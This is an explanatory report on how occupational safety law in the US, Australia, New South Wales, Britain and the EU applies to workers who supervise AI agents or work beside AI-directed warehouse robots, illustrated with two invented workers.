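# Occupational safety law for workers who supervise or work alongside AI systems

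## Who these workers are, how they can be harmed, and which laws apply

Occupational safety law sets out what employers, and some others, must do to keep work from injuring people or making them ill. Familiar hazards include unguarded machines, toxic chemicals and falls. Two newer groups of workers raise questions about how far the law extends. Some employees spend the day supervising AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps without a person directing each one. Others work alongside robots that run on AI software. An overseer is any employee whose job includes checking, approving or correcting what AI systems do, regardless of the job title in their contract.

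### An overseer and a picker

Two invented workers, Ruth and Omar, can stand for the two groups.

Ruth works in customer service for an online retailer. Six AI agents answer customers by chat, and each can look up orders, change addresses and issue small refunds on its own. For a larger refund, say $400, the agent sends a request to Ruth's screen, where a clock shows how long the customer has been waiting for her to approve or refuse it. Between requests, she reads finished conversations and marks mistakes. A software company built the agents, and Ruth's employer decided that one person would watch six of them.

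Ruth does two kinds of oversight work, which Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. A person in the loop must contribute before the process can produce any output, while a person on the loop stands outside the process and can correct or override it. Ruth is in the loop when she approves a refund and on the loop when she reads transcripts. Faas and colleagues add that a person who approves every request as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

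Real overseers do both sorts of job. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's chats with 159 students, on top of their ordinary teaching. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 17 software developers, 12 of them at one company. Outsource Accelerator reports that each teleoperator in Manila looks after up to 50 shelf-stocking robots in Japanese convenience stores, and takes over with a headset and joystick when a robot fails, about 4% of the time. ASAPP, which sells customer-service AI, describes staff who approve and guide its agents in real time, much as Ruth does.

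It is hard to say how many such workers there are. CMSWire reports a projection by the research firm Gartner that the "bot supervisor" will be a prominent role by 2033. In Intercom's *Transformation in action*, a vendor survey, 45% of customer-support teams said they had added AI duties to job descriptions. Adding these duties does not make someone a full-time overseer, and vendors have an interest in the trend. Still, work seems to be shifting towards oversight. The British Safety Council's *AI is changing what is expected of humans at work* summarises a paper by Lara Shemtob of Imperial College London, who describes the shift as a move "from execution to stewardship", in which the worker stops doing the task but remains accountable for it.

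Omar picks orders in a warehouse. For most of his shift, he stands at a station while mobile robots bring shelves to him. A screen shows him an item, he moves it from the shelf to a box, and the next shelf arrives. He spends the rest of the shift clearing fallen goods from the floor where the robots travel. Software decides which shelf comes next and how soon. This arrangement is common at Amazon, where most of the more than one million robots carry shelves to workers, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026), citing BBC News. GeekWire puts the number of people in Amazon's warehouses at about 1.2 million.

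### How the work can hurt them

Sadowski and Howard (2025) argue in *Practical Strategies to Manage AI Hazards in the Workplace* that because software has no physical form, an algorithm cannot directly create a new physical, chemical or biological hazard, though it can change the danger of a machine it controls. It can directly create psychosocial hazards, which are features of work, such as excessive demands or low job control, that can cause psychological or physical harm. Safe Work Australia, the national body that wrote Australia's model safety laws, also counts poor support, unclear roles, unfair procedures and exposure to traumatic material among these hazards.

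The most obvious harm is physical injury. For example, a robot might fail to detect Omar and crush his foot against a rack. Safe Work Australia's *Example opportunities and risks of AI and digital technologies* (2026) lists failed proximity sensors as one possible cause of such an accident, and warns that a system update may disable a sensor or an alarm by mistake. A safe robot can therefore become dangerous without any visible change.

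Pace and repetition can also injure Omar, even without a collision. The robots spare him the walk between shelves, so he spends that time reaching, and after some months his shoulder gives out. Safe Work Australia points out that automation tends to leave people with the repetitive, dexterous movements that machines still do badly. Software that sets the pace adds to the strain if Omar cannot slow it. The Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research body, proposes in *How to make AI healthier and safer for workers* (2026) that systems be matched to the pace of human capabilities from the design stage on.

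Ruth's main risk is mental, from both overload and monotony. At two in the afternoon, four agents send her requests within a minute, each with its own time limit and each from a different conversation that she has not read. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain that to approve a step carefully, a reviewer has to judge it as an expert would, foresee its side effects, and keep in mind the agent's plan and what it has already done. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face a stream of these requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. At ten in the morning, Ruth may read thirty faultless transcripts in a row. Safe Work Australia treats both the concentrated load that remains after routine tasks have gone and the dullness of reviewing a machine's output as hazards. Both can occur in one shift, so workload alone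 is a poor measure of her job.

Some overseers have to look at disturbing material. Staff who helped train the chatbot at Elon Musk's company xAI received a waiver saying their jobs would expose them to violent, sexual or otherwise disturbing content, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. Business Insider reported that some of the company's workers had come across AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Employers may underrate this hazard if they believe that viewing such material on a screen makes it less harmful, a belief Safe Work Australia warns against.

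The last type of harm is being blamed for a machine's error. Fortune (2026) recounts that the Financial Times traced a December 2025 outage in part of Amazon's cloud service to engineers who had let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes. Amazon disputes this. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, a spokesperson attributes the outage to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. Amazon may well be right about the access controls, but for the engineers, this explanation still places the fault with a user. Safe Work Australia lists it as a health risk in itself that workers may be held responsible, within the firm or even in law, for an AI system's decisions that they can neither control nor explain. Ruth could be blamed in this way because her name is on every refund she approves.

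### Which law does what

Four bodies of law bear on these harms, and they operate at different moments. Omar's crushed foot could bring all of them into play.

| Body of law | When it operates | Who owes the duty | What it means for Omar's foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention law | Before harm | The employer; in Australia also other businesses, designers, officers and workers | The employer must already have controlled the risk of collision |
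| Workers' compensation | After harm | The employer, usually through an insurer | The insurer pays for treatment and part of the lost wages, without proof of fault |
| Reporting rules | After harm | The employer | The employer logs the injury and tells the regulator if it is grave enough |
| Product rules | Before sale, and again if a defect appears | The maker, and often the importer or seller | The maker must design the robot for safe use and answer for defects |

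The column on who owes each duty is simplified, because countries assign these duties to different parties. The United States puts the main preventive duty on employers, and Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, notes that an employer's general duty extends only to its own employees. If an outsourcing company employs Ruth and its client, the retailer, sets the length of her queue, only the outsourcing company owes her that duty. Australia's model laws bind any "person conducting a business or undertaking", a wider class than employers. Safe Work Australia explains that businesses with duties in the same matter must consult and coordinate with one another. They must also consult workers, including before introducing technology that may affect health and safety. Designers of AI and digital technologies have their own duty under these laws, and must tell the businesses that use their products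 about the risks they found.

Most of the argument about AI in prevention law concerns the general duty, which requires employers to keep workers safe from hazards of any kind, without naming each hazard. Versions of this duty differ in strength. OSHA (2003), the US federal workplace safety regulator, lists four things that must be proved to establish a violation of the American version: the employer left its employees exposed to a hazard, the hazard was recognised, it was causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and there was a feasible and useful way to correct it. Omar's robot fits these criteria fairly easily, but Ruth's exhaustion fits them badly because the harm must be physical and serious. The Australian duty covers psychosocial risks as well as physical ones.

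Neither country requires perfect safety. In Australia a business must eliminate risks or, failing that, minimise them "so far as is reasonably practicable". Safe Work Australia's *Interpretive Guideline—Model Work Health and Safety Act* lists the factors to weigh: how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, what the business knows or ought to know about it, and what suitable remedies exist. Only after weighing these does the business consider cost, including whether it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. If Ruth's employer could relieve her by changing a setting, it would struggle to justify not doing so. It would have a stronger case against adding a second overseer to every shift, which costs a salary, but only once it had assessed how likely and how serious the harm to Ruth was. Because her hazard is so new, the evidence on those points matters a great deal.

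### The hierarchy of controls, applied to Ruth

Safety specialists rank possible remedies in a fixed order called the hierarchy of controls. *Hierarchy of Controls*, published by NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, lists five levels: eliminating the hazard, substituting something safer, adding engineering controls that keep the hazard away from the worker, adding administrative controls such as training and rest breaks, and issuing personal protective equipment. The first three rank higher because they require little effort from the people they protect. For example, a guard on a saw still protects an operator who is tired.

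Nobody designed this ranking for a desk job, but most of it carries over to Ruth:

- Elimination would take the live approvals away. The retailer could let a fixed rule settle ordinary refunds and send the contested ones to staff who handle the whole case themselves.
- Substitution might replace the live queue with review in batches, with no customer waiting. NIOSH advises checking the new risks of any substitute, and there is one here: Ruth would catch a bad refund later.
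- An engineering control could sit in the software. It might show her one request at a time, hold an agent's further requests while she has one open, and stop the waiting clock when she takes a break.
- Administrative controls include rotation to other work, rest breaks, a lower number of agents per person and training in the signs of fatigue.
- Protective equipment has almost no counterpart. Nothing that Ruth can wear will protect her from too many decisions.

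Doing this raises two difficulties. First, the employer often cannot apply the more effective measures. Sadowski and Howard distinguish controls through work design, which the organisation using the system can carry out, from controls through software design, which only the developer can apply. Ruth's employer can change her rota, but it can limit her queue only if the vendor built in that option. Second, Ruth is herself a safeguard. Safe Work Australia includes human oversight among the measures that a business might use to control the risks of AI. Removing her approvals to protect her, unlike fitting a guard to a press, may therefore expose customers or other workers to the errors she would have caught.

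### Four views, and where they part

One view is that existing duties already cover AI. Safe Work Australia, for example, says the process for managing the risks "remains the same as for any workplace hazard". Another is that algorithmic management, the use of software to allocate, pace, monitor or evaluate people's work, needs legal duties of its own. The aim, as a supporter of the New South Wales bill put it in a speech quoted by the law firm Mallesons, is for managers to answer for the human impact of tasks they delegate to an algorithm. A third view is that the law should require makers to build safety into their machines, because the best controls are part of the original design. A fourth is that the law should limit how many systems an overseer watches and for how long. Mitchell and colleagues supply much of the reasoning for this view, but they ask employers for rotation and fatigue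 training rather than proposing a legal cap.

These four views can overlap, and a government could adopt parts of each. They differ on what current law fails to address. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that unions and industry in Australia disagree about whether AI requires further safeguards. Much of the disagreement is about facts.

The case for limiting workload depends on whether oversight harms the people who do it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI systems weakens the attention and skill that oversight requires. That could make Ruth worse at checking without making her ill. Limits under safety law would require evidence that the work harms her health, or at least that her errors injure someone else.

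In Omar's case, it is unclear whether robots reduce injuries. Amazon says they take over the most hazardous tasks, but a study reported in IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) found that robotic warehouses had fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. That result could support calls for both better-built machines and rules on work pace.

Workers' compensation exists for injuries like a crushed foot, but it may not cover Ruth's exhaustion, depending on where she lives. If it doesn't, she and her family bear a cost that her employer's choice of six agents helped create, and employers have less reason to prevent harm when they don't bear its cost.

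The Institute for Work & Health advises organisations to check their incident reports for signs that an AI system contributed. This works only if the reports mention the system. An entry for Omar's shoulder may record a strain and nine lost days but omit the software that set his pace, and Ruth may not appear in the log at all. If the records miss such cases, a low count of AI-related injuries is weak evidence that the existing duties are working.

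## The view that existing safety duties already cover AI

The case for this view is that a duty which names no particular hazard also covers hazards nobody foresaw when the law passed. The American general duty clause dates from 1970, and in 2014 a federal appeals court applied it to work with killer whales, which the statute does not mention. OSHA had cited the marine park SeaWorld for letting trainers work close to the whales during live shows. The court agreed that the company had to separate them with a barrier or a minimum distance, as OSHA recounts in the Federal Register notice *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025). The Congressional Research Service, in *The OSH Act*, calls the clause a catchall, which Congress apparently adopted because OSHA could not practically write standards for every type of job.

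Detailed rules go out of date faster than general duties. OSHA's lockout/tagout standard requires workers to cut off a machine's power and secure the switch before they service it. According to SHRM, an association for human resources staff, a lawyer from Ogletree Deakins complained at a House hearing in May 2026 that many employers still use manual lockout controls developed in the 1980s. The Department of Labor now plans to revise the standard to account for newer technology. Supporters of general duties can fairly ask whether a statute written for the AI agents of 2026 would stay current any longer.

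Sadowski and Howard offer a scientific version of the argument. They report Sadowski's proposal that safety specialists can understand AI hazards through established principles, because the usual methods of measuring exposure can show how an algorithm affects a workplace even when nobody knows how it works. An inspector could count how often Omar reaches above his shoulder before and after a software update, without knowing how the software picks the next shelf. Sadowski's proposal is still preliminary. He based it on an informal literature review and conversations with practitioners, and he calls for research that links particular features of algorithms to health outcomes.

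Some Republicans in the US House hold a looser version of the view. Bloomberg Law's *AI Adds New Element to the Work-Safety Debate on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that they pressed for a more flexible, industry-led approach at the May hearing. In his *Opening Statement*, subcommittee chairman Ryan Mackenzie (2026) praised companies whose safety systems go beyond what regulations require. He said that regulation has often struggled to keep pace with changes in work, and he did not mention the general duty clause. These legislators share Safe Work Australia's preference for adaptable policy, but they rely more on employers' initiative than on a broad legal duty. WisPolitics reports that at an earlier hearing their colleague Glenn Grothman put responsibility on employers and said they should be wary of delegating it to AI.

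### The Australian guidance in four steps

Safe Work Australia's guidance of July 2026 is the fullest statement of the view. According to the guidance, a business must identify the hazards, assess the risks if it does not already know them, control those risks, and then monitor and review the controls. A business would follow the same steps for a noisy machine.

Ruth's employer would identify hazards by comparing her job with Safe Work Australia's long list of examples, several of which fit. The list includes dull review work, blame for an AI system's decisions, and workers who lack the authority or knowledge to override a system. Customers who dislike dealing with a chatbot may also abuse staff, especially if nobody told them they were talking to software. Omar's employer would find his hazards on the list too, including a pace set by a computer and a robot that moves unexpectedly.

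The guidance is least specific about how to assess risks. A business has to consider how long, how often and how severely a hazard affects people, and Safe Work Australia adds that hazards can combine and change one another. The guidance sets no limit on the number of agents per overseer or the hours spent reading transcripts. That may be sensible, since the number of agents one person can safely oversee on refund requests could be far too high for hospital records. But an employer who wants to know whether six agents are too many for a particular worker won't find the answer in the guidance.

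Safe Work Australia suggests that a business automating a process let workers change the pace, switch tasks or pause for a break, so that the remaining work does not become more intense. It also suggests bringing in IT and safety specialists, and choosing software with settings that protect health. It cautions against relying on software alone to detect fatigue, because people may then ignore the signs in their own bodies.

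Reviewing safety controls matters more for AI than for most equipment because AI changes so often. A business must review its controls when they don't work, when it finds a new hazard, when consultation shows the need, or when a health and safety representative reasonably asks for a review. It must also review them before a change likely to bring new risks that the controls may not handle. Safe Work Australia gives a software update as an example. If Ruth's vendor releases a new version of the agents every month, her employer may have to check each time whether the update will send her more requests or harder ones.

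The designers' duty starts earlier. They must decide what the system is for and what its limits are, research its risks, and consult on them. They must also tell businesses what they have done about each hazard and what remains for the business to do. In principle, this duty could give Ruth's employer the queue limit it cannot build for itself.

In practice, it may be hard to tell who is responsible for what. HSF Kramer, which agrees that existing duties apply, asks how a company director can verify a safety system that is hard to audit by ordinary methods, and how far a business may rely on its AI supplier's expertise. Although Safe Work Australia says the process stays the same, the firm reports that the agency also sees a need for clearer definitions of roles where AI contributes to a breach that no human intended.

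### The American clause, element by element

OSHA can use the general duty clause only where no specific standard covers the hazard. The *Field Operations Manual*, OSHA's handbook for inspectors, gives the example of forklifts. The forklift standard covers a driver who leaves the vehicle unattended but does not require seat belts, so OSHA can use the clause against an employer who ignores the danger of a forklift tipping over. For Omar's robots, an inspector would likewise look for a standard first and use the clause for any hazards it did not cover.

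The inspector then has to name a hazard, meaning a condition or practice at work that could cause death or serious physical harm. The lack of a safety measure is not a hazard in this sense. In the manual's example, the hazard is sanding that throws sparks near magnesium dust, not the lack of ventilation. So OSHA could not cite Ruth's employer for failing to limit the number of agents. It would have to describe the dangerous condition, perhaps as timed requests that arrive faster than a person can read them. The hazard in Omar's case is easier to describe because robots travel through a space where people walk around picking up fallen goods.

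The duty covers only the employer's own employees, but OSHA does not identify the employer solely by who pays the worker. The most important factor is who controls how people do their work. Even if an outsourcing company pays Ruth, OSHA would have some grounds for calling the retailer her employer if the retailer's settings determine which request she sees and how long she has for it.

A hazard can count as recognized because the employer knows about it, because the industry does or, in flagrant cases, because it is common sense. For Omar, a printed warning from the robot's maker or a few near misses would probably be enough. Ruth's industry is young, and OSHA generally can't rely on what a different industry recognizes. Government studies count only if the employer or its industry knows about them and accepts them as valid. Her best evidence would be her employer's own records, such as a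 memo about errors late in the shift, or repeated complaints to a manager. Infrequent, off-hand remarks would not be enough.

Ruth's case is weakest on the severity of the harm. OSHA considers a body impaired when part of it becomes useless or works much less well, even temporarily. Its examples include crushing, fractures, strains and musculoskeletal disorders, so Omar's shoulder can qualify as well as his foot. OSHA has already cited Amazon under the clause for ergonomic hazards. The listed illnesses include cancer, poisoning, hearing loss and impairment of the central nervous system, but not depression, anxiety or burnout. A lawyer could try to add them because the list is open-ended, but an illness that takes months to develop requires expert testimony that it is likely to result in serious physical harm. OSHA may cite only serious hazards under this clause, so it cannot bring a lesser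 charge. If it cannot cite the employer, it can send a hazard alert letter that describes the problem and suggests corrections.

Some employment lawyers read the clause more broadly. *Stress, Burnout, and Safety* (2026), an Ogletree Deakins article in the National Law Review, advises employers that OSHA uses it to address psychological risks. According to the article, OSHA would have to show that stressors specific to the worksite were a recognised hazard, that the employer knew about them, and that it did too little although feasible remedies existed. But the article's examples of past use involve workplace violence, severe harassment and other traumatic events, especially those linked to physical injury. Working through a queue of refunds does not carry the risk of physical injury that a nurse faces from a violent patient. The commission that hears appeals against OSHA's citations has consistently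 upheld those for workplace violence, unlike those for heat stress, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site. Heat can kill, so a citation may fail even when the danger is plainly physical.

Finally, OSHA must identify a feasible way to remove or significantly reduce the hazard. It can point to other employers' practices, the manufacturer's recommendations, or a measure that the employer planned but never carried out. Omar's robots could slow down or stop when a person enters their area. For Ruth, OSHA might propose software that shows one request at a time, but if few employers have tried this, OSHA would need an expert to say that it works. The shortage of research on overseers therefore weakens her case on both the harm and the remedy.

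### Proving what an employer knew

OSHA must also show that the employer knew of the hazardous condition, or could have known with reasonable diligence. Douglas Parker, who became head of OSHA in 2021, discussed this requirement before a House subcommittee in February 2026. In his *Testimony*, Parker (2026) explains that when inspectors find a hazard related to AI, they must decide what the employer knew before they can issue a citation. He says that decision will depend on what data the system collects and analyses, and on how the employer uses it.

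AI systems record so much that they could make an employer's knowledge of a hazard easier to prove than it is for older hazards, provided that inspectors know which records to ask for and can interpret them. Suppose that warehouse robots have made forty emergency stops at the same corner, and the software logged every one, but no manager opened the log. Under OSHA's manual, it counts against an employer if a hazard lasted for some time, or if the employer did not regularly inspect for hazards that were easy to identify. The log entries might meet that test, or the employer might answer that nobody would think to look there. An employer would have a harder time claiming ignorance if a manager's dashboard displayed a worker's response times and error rate all day.

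Parker therefore asks Congress to help agencies build technical skill. He considers the debate over whether to regulate AI misplaced, because an agency cannot do its existing job in workplaces it does not understand. He also repeats a set of strategies from NIOSH, which Sadowski and Howard describe as options for managing risk:

- Employers, workers and safety staff learn enough computer science to manage the systems.
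- Developers and safety specialists evaluate a system together, including whether it does in operation what its designers intended.
- Independent auditors assess its risks, with access to how the algorithm works.
- A certification scheme rewards developers who build trustworthy systems and lets buyers check that they did.
- Safety practitioners assemble detailed evidence that a system is safe to operate, for example in a "safety case".

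None of these is compulsory, and Parker says they all depend on employers willing to commit to safety. They could still support the general duty, since an audit or evaluation leaves a record of what the employer learned, but that might tempt a cautious employer to avoid learning anything. Under OSHA's manual, inspectors do not normally use a voluntary safety audit as the basis for a charge of wilful violation, which slightly reduces the temptation. An employer whose audit finds a hazard must still correct it promptly.

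Parker only partly agrees that existing safety duties already cover AI. He thinks some of OSHA's safety standards are too outdated to accommodate AI-enabled technology and need revision. He also describes how psychological pressure can lead to physical harm. Workers who fear that software is counting their time "off task" may skip water and bathroom breaks, or speed up until they hurt themselves. OSHA might therefore be able to address some psychosocial hazards through their physical effects. This would help Omar more than Ruth, whose main risk is mental exhaustion.

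### The British and European duties

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to ensure their employees' health, safety and welfare so far as is reasonably practicable. It defines personal injury to include impairment of a person's mental condition, so Ruth would not face the obstacle she faces in the United States. The HSE, the British safety regulator, says the Act applies whatever the technology because it sets goals without prescribing how to reach them. Employers must assess the risks of any use of AI that affects health and safety, including cyber security threats, and put controls in place. The HSE released this position in January 2026, according to HSE Network's *A look at the HSE’s regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

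The HSE hopes to reach a point where AI risk is "no longer novel" and businesses manage it like any other. For 2026/27, the regulator plans new guidance on how the law applies to AI and research on how handing mental work to machines affects human performance in high-hazard industries. The government has also stated, in a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament, that the Act's section on articles for use at work applies to AI and machine learning software. Suppliers must carry out whatever testing is necessary to ensure safety, but they have to devise the tests themselves.

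The European Union's Framework Directive 89/391, adopted in 1989, obliges employers to ensure workers' safety and health in every aspect related to the work. Member states implement it through their own laws. One of its principles of prevention is to adapt work to the individual, in particular to relieve monotonous work and work at a predetermined rate. This wording describes Ruth's thirty faultless transcripts and Omar's stream of shelves quite well, although the drafters were presumably thinking of assembly lines. That is good evidence that existing safety duties can cover new kinds of work.

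### OSHA's position, and its plan to narrow the clause

OSHA has announced no rule on AI. In his *ASSP 2026 Conference & Expo Remarks* in June, OSHA head Dave Keeling (2026) said AI and robotics are transforming industries and spoke of training workers to adapt. He described software that helps OSHA's own inspectors and separately urged more openness about stress at work. He did not connect AI with stress or say how the general duty clause applies to either.

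In a Federal Register notice of July 2025, OSHA proposed to limit the clause. It adopted the argument that Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, made in his dissent in the SeaWorld case. The clause would no longer cover a hazard that is integral to a professional or performance-based occupation if removing the hazard would fundamentally alter the activity. OSHA intends the change for athletes, stunt performers and animal trainers, and estimates that it would affect about 1,100 entertainers and sports workers and 385 people in other jobs. The proposal was still pending in July 2026, when J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that public hearings on several rules, including this one, would start on August 19.

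Neither Ruth nor Omar would lose much directly, since people can approve refunds and pick orders without getting hurt. But the proposed list of sectors is open-ended and OSHA has not defined the key terms, so a company that pays people to label violent AI output could argue that looking at violence is the essence of the job.

OSHA's reasoning, which may matter more than the rule, relies on the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court blocked OSHA's vaccine-or-test mandate on similar grounds in 2022. An employer could use the same argument against a broad campaign to apply the clause to AI, although a citation over one robot at one warehouse would hardly raise a question of that size. OSHA, which enforces the clause in the United States, is now less sure of the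 supporters' main argument, that a general phrase can cover things its drafters never imagined.

### Whether anyone enforces the duty

Critics object that a duty changes little if nobody enforces it against software. Staffing figures in the United States support this objection. Parker told the May hearing that OSHA has fewer than 700 compliance officers and that the shortage leaves some of the hazards workers complain about unaddressed, SHRM reports. Keeling has said that he will not measure success by the number of inspections or citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority*, though the headline says he also wants more inspectors. Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Renews Warehouse Safety Emphasis Program and Expands Inspection Guidance* (2026) reports that OSHA extended its programme of warehouse inspections for five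 years in August 2026, so Omar is more likely than Ruth to see an inspector.

Supporters can reply that weak enforcement calls for more inspectors, not another statute that the current inspectors would have no time to apply. New South Wales offers some evidence for this. On October 9, 2026, its regulator, SafeWork NSW, announced its largest ever operation on psychosocial hazards, with six weeks of inspections across all industries. The Hawkesbury Gazette's *SafeWork NSW launches largest workplace psychological safety operation* (2026) reports that inspectors had visited more than 200 workplaces in a round in May and June and issued more than 80 improvement notices. The new operation includes return visits to check that those businesses complied.

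In March, SafeWork NSW announced 51 additional posts, including 20 psychosocial inspectors (*New mental health safety inspectors now supporting workers and businesses*, 2026). Since July 1, businesses have had to follow the relevant codes of practice or manage the risk at least as well in some other way. People raise psychological harm in 20.5% of their requests to the regulator. Penalties are heavier than in the United States. The most serious offences, which involve recklessness or gross negligence, carry up to ten years in prison, whereas OSHA cannot base a criminal case on the general duty clause, even if a worker dies.

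So a regulator can enforce a general duty against harm that leaves no visible injury, but it is less certain that one will do so when the harm comes from software. The Gazette's account mentions excessive workloads, bullying and traumatic events, but not AI, and the notices could all concern ordinary management failures. An inspector could use existing powers to ask Ruth's employer how it assessed her workload. To go further, the inspector would have to understand the settings that determine how requests reach her, which is the kind of skill Parker wants agencies to acquire.

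The reply works less well in the United States. More inspectors could help Omar, whose injuries fit the clause, but could do little for Ruth as long as the statute requires death or serious physical harm, a requirement only Congress can change. New South Wales has inspectors who specialise in mental health and a duty that covers it, yet its legislators still added a duty on work that digital systems allocate.

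## The view that AI which directs work needs its own legal duties

Supporters of a separate duty argue that an employer can more easily deny responsibility for a program's instructions than for a foreman's. If a foreman tells a warehouse worker to pick faster and the worker injures his shoulder, nobody doubts that the employer gave the order. If a program cuts the time allowed between shelves, the employer can argue that it bought a standard product, that the vendor tuned it, and that no manager chose the new pace. A court might well reject this argument, but someone would first have to bring the case and win it. The New South Wales government and the unions wanted a statute that ruled out the argument.

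The unions also complain that nobody outside management can see how such a system works. A safety representative can see that a saw's guard is missing, but can't inspect the rule that picks Omar's next shelf in the same way, because it is a setting in a program. In a submission to a national review of safety law, the Australian Council of Trade Unions, or ACTU (2026), asked for stronger rights for unions and elected health and safety representatives. McNamara (2026) reports in *Worker union criticises ‘uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric’ AI rollout* that the Australian Services Union has asked a federal parliamentary committee for more openness about the changes that employers expect AI to bring.

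Sadowski would answer that an inspector can measure a system's effects on people without knowing how it works. Those measurements are enough to show that Omar reaches too often. But an employer only has to do what is reasonably practicable, so the inspector must also show that a less demanding setting existed and what it would have cost. Somebody has to look at the system's settings to establish this.

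The complaint about responsibility is weaker as a matter of law. Safe Work Australia's guidance already treats workloads set by an algorithm as the business's responsibility. In *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*, the state regulator, SafeWork NSW, describes part of the new law as a "clarification" of a duty that businesses already owed. Clarifying a duty can still be worthwhile, because employers are less likely to need a court to explain an obligation that is written plainly.

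### What the New South Wales Act requires

The New South Wales parliament passed the Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act on February 12, 2026. According to Shadow AI Watch, a site that follows AI at work, the state was the first Australian jurisdiction to write AI and algorithms explicitly into its safety statute. OHS Reps' *NSW PASSES DIGITAL WORK SYSTEMS ACT 2026* quotes Mark Morey, secretary of the union federation Unions NSW, calling the Act a "breakthrough for hundreds of thousands of workers".

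The Act defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". This covers Ruth's six agents, Omar's robots and the software that directs them. It also covers many other systems, and its breadth is one of the employers' complaints.

Two duties use the definition. The first, section 19(3)(c1), is part of the primary duty of care. According to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, a business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of digital work systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. The business owes this duty both to the people it engages and to those whose work it influences or directs, so the retailer would owe it to Ruth even if an outsourcing company employed her.

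The second is section 21A, which concerns the allocation of work by a digital work system. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) gives the wording that the lower house sent to the upper house. A business must ensure, again so far as is reasonably practicable, that this allocation does not put a worker's health and safety at risk. It must also consider whether the allocation creates any of these risks:

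- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for assessing and tracking workers' performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination in practices or decisions

The upper house then amended the bill, mostly to limit the unions' inspection power and to delay the start. It kept the duty about allocating work and that duty's list of risks.

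The bill does not qualify the obligation to consider the four risks with the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer charged with setting Omar an unsafe pace can point to the cost of slowing it, but that defence would not excuse a failure to consider whether the pace was excessive. An inspector could ask to see the assessment, and its absence would be a problem for the employer even if no one had been hurt. This is probably the most useful thing section 21A adds to the general duty. Lawyers at Ashurst have advised clients to assess the risks of their digital work systems with the section in mind.

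An employer could consider a risk without removing it, though, and the section does not define "excessive" or "unreasonable". Omar's employer therefore cannot use it to work out how many shelves an hour are too many. The national guidance has the same problem, but the section does require the employer to consider the question.

Holding Redlich, another law firm, reaches the conclusion that supporters wanted, which is that a business remains responsible for the resulting safety risks even when an "upstream" algorithm allocates the work automatically. An employer could still argue that it did not know what the algorithm was doing, because what is reasonably practicable depends partly on what a business knows or ought to know, but it would then be admitting that it had let the algorithm allocate work without finding out how it did so.

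### Whether the duties have started

The Act received assent on February 18, 2026, but only the provisions that let SafeWork NSW prepare guidelines on union inspection took effect. In June, the regulator was still drafting those guidelines, and neither of the two main duties was in force.

Lawyers disagree about how closely the duties depend on the guidelines. Holding Redlich reads the Act as allowing the government to start the duties by proclamation at any time, and says only the inspection power has to wait for the guidelines. SafeWork NSW says all the outstanding changes will start on a date the government announces, at least a month after it publishes the guidelines. Mallesons agrees with SafeWork NSW about most of the changes. Whichever reading of the Act is right, SafeWork NSW's account is the better guide to what the government intends.

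The process is slow. SafeWork NSW planned two rounds of talks with selected stakeholders, then a public consultation of four to six weeks on a draft. With the month's delay after publication, this timetable puts at least two months between the draft and the start of the duties. The Act therefore produced no enforcement in its first months, and SafeWork NSW relied on older law for the improvement notices it issued after its May and June inspections.

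The review of the Act may come too early to show whether the duties prevent an injury that develops slowly, like Omar's. The minister must review the Act after the review provision has been in force for 12 months, and must table a report in parliament within 18. If that provision began on assent, as Holding Redlich's account suggests, the report is due by August 2027. By then the duties may have operated for only a few months.

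### Does section 21A cover an overseer?

The drafters seem to have had workers like Omar in mind. Software decides which shelf he gets and when, so a digital work system clearly allocates his work. If the software ranks him against other pickers, the risk about metrics also applies.

Ruth's position is less clear. Each refund request on her screen could count as an allocation of work, since a machine chose who would deal with it. If so, her employer would have to consider whether the requests add up to an excessive workload.

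An employer's lawyer would say that a manager allocated Ruth's work by deciding that one person would watch six agents, and that a manager's decision is not a digital work system. On this view, the agents do their own work and sometimes need permission, but they do not allocate anything. The bill's wording supports both sides in part. The duty to ensure safety applies to allocation "by" a digital work system, but the duty to consider the four risks applies to allocation "by or using" one. A manager who relies on a forecast from the software to set Ruth's number of agents is arguably allocating work using the system, even if the system does not allocate the work itself.

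Whether software allocates the work of reading transcripts depends on a small design choice. It does if it picks thirty conversations and sends them to a reviewer, but not if she opens a folder and chooses thirty herself, even though the work is equally dull.

The section fits worst where overseers start the work themselves. A software developer might start eight coding agents before lunch and come back to eight sets of changes that she must read and approve. She allocated work to the agents, and no system assigned the checking to her in the ordinary sense. Yet she may have more to read than she can read carefully, and her workload grows as the agents get faster.

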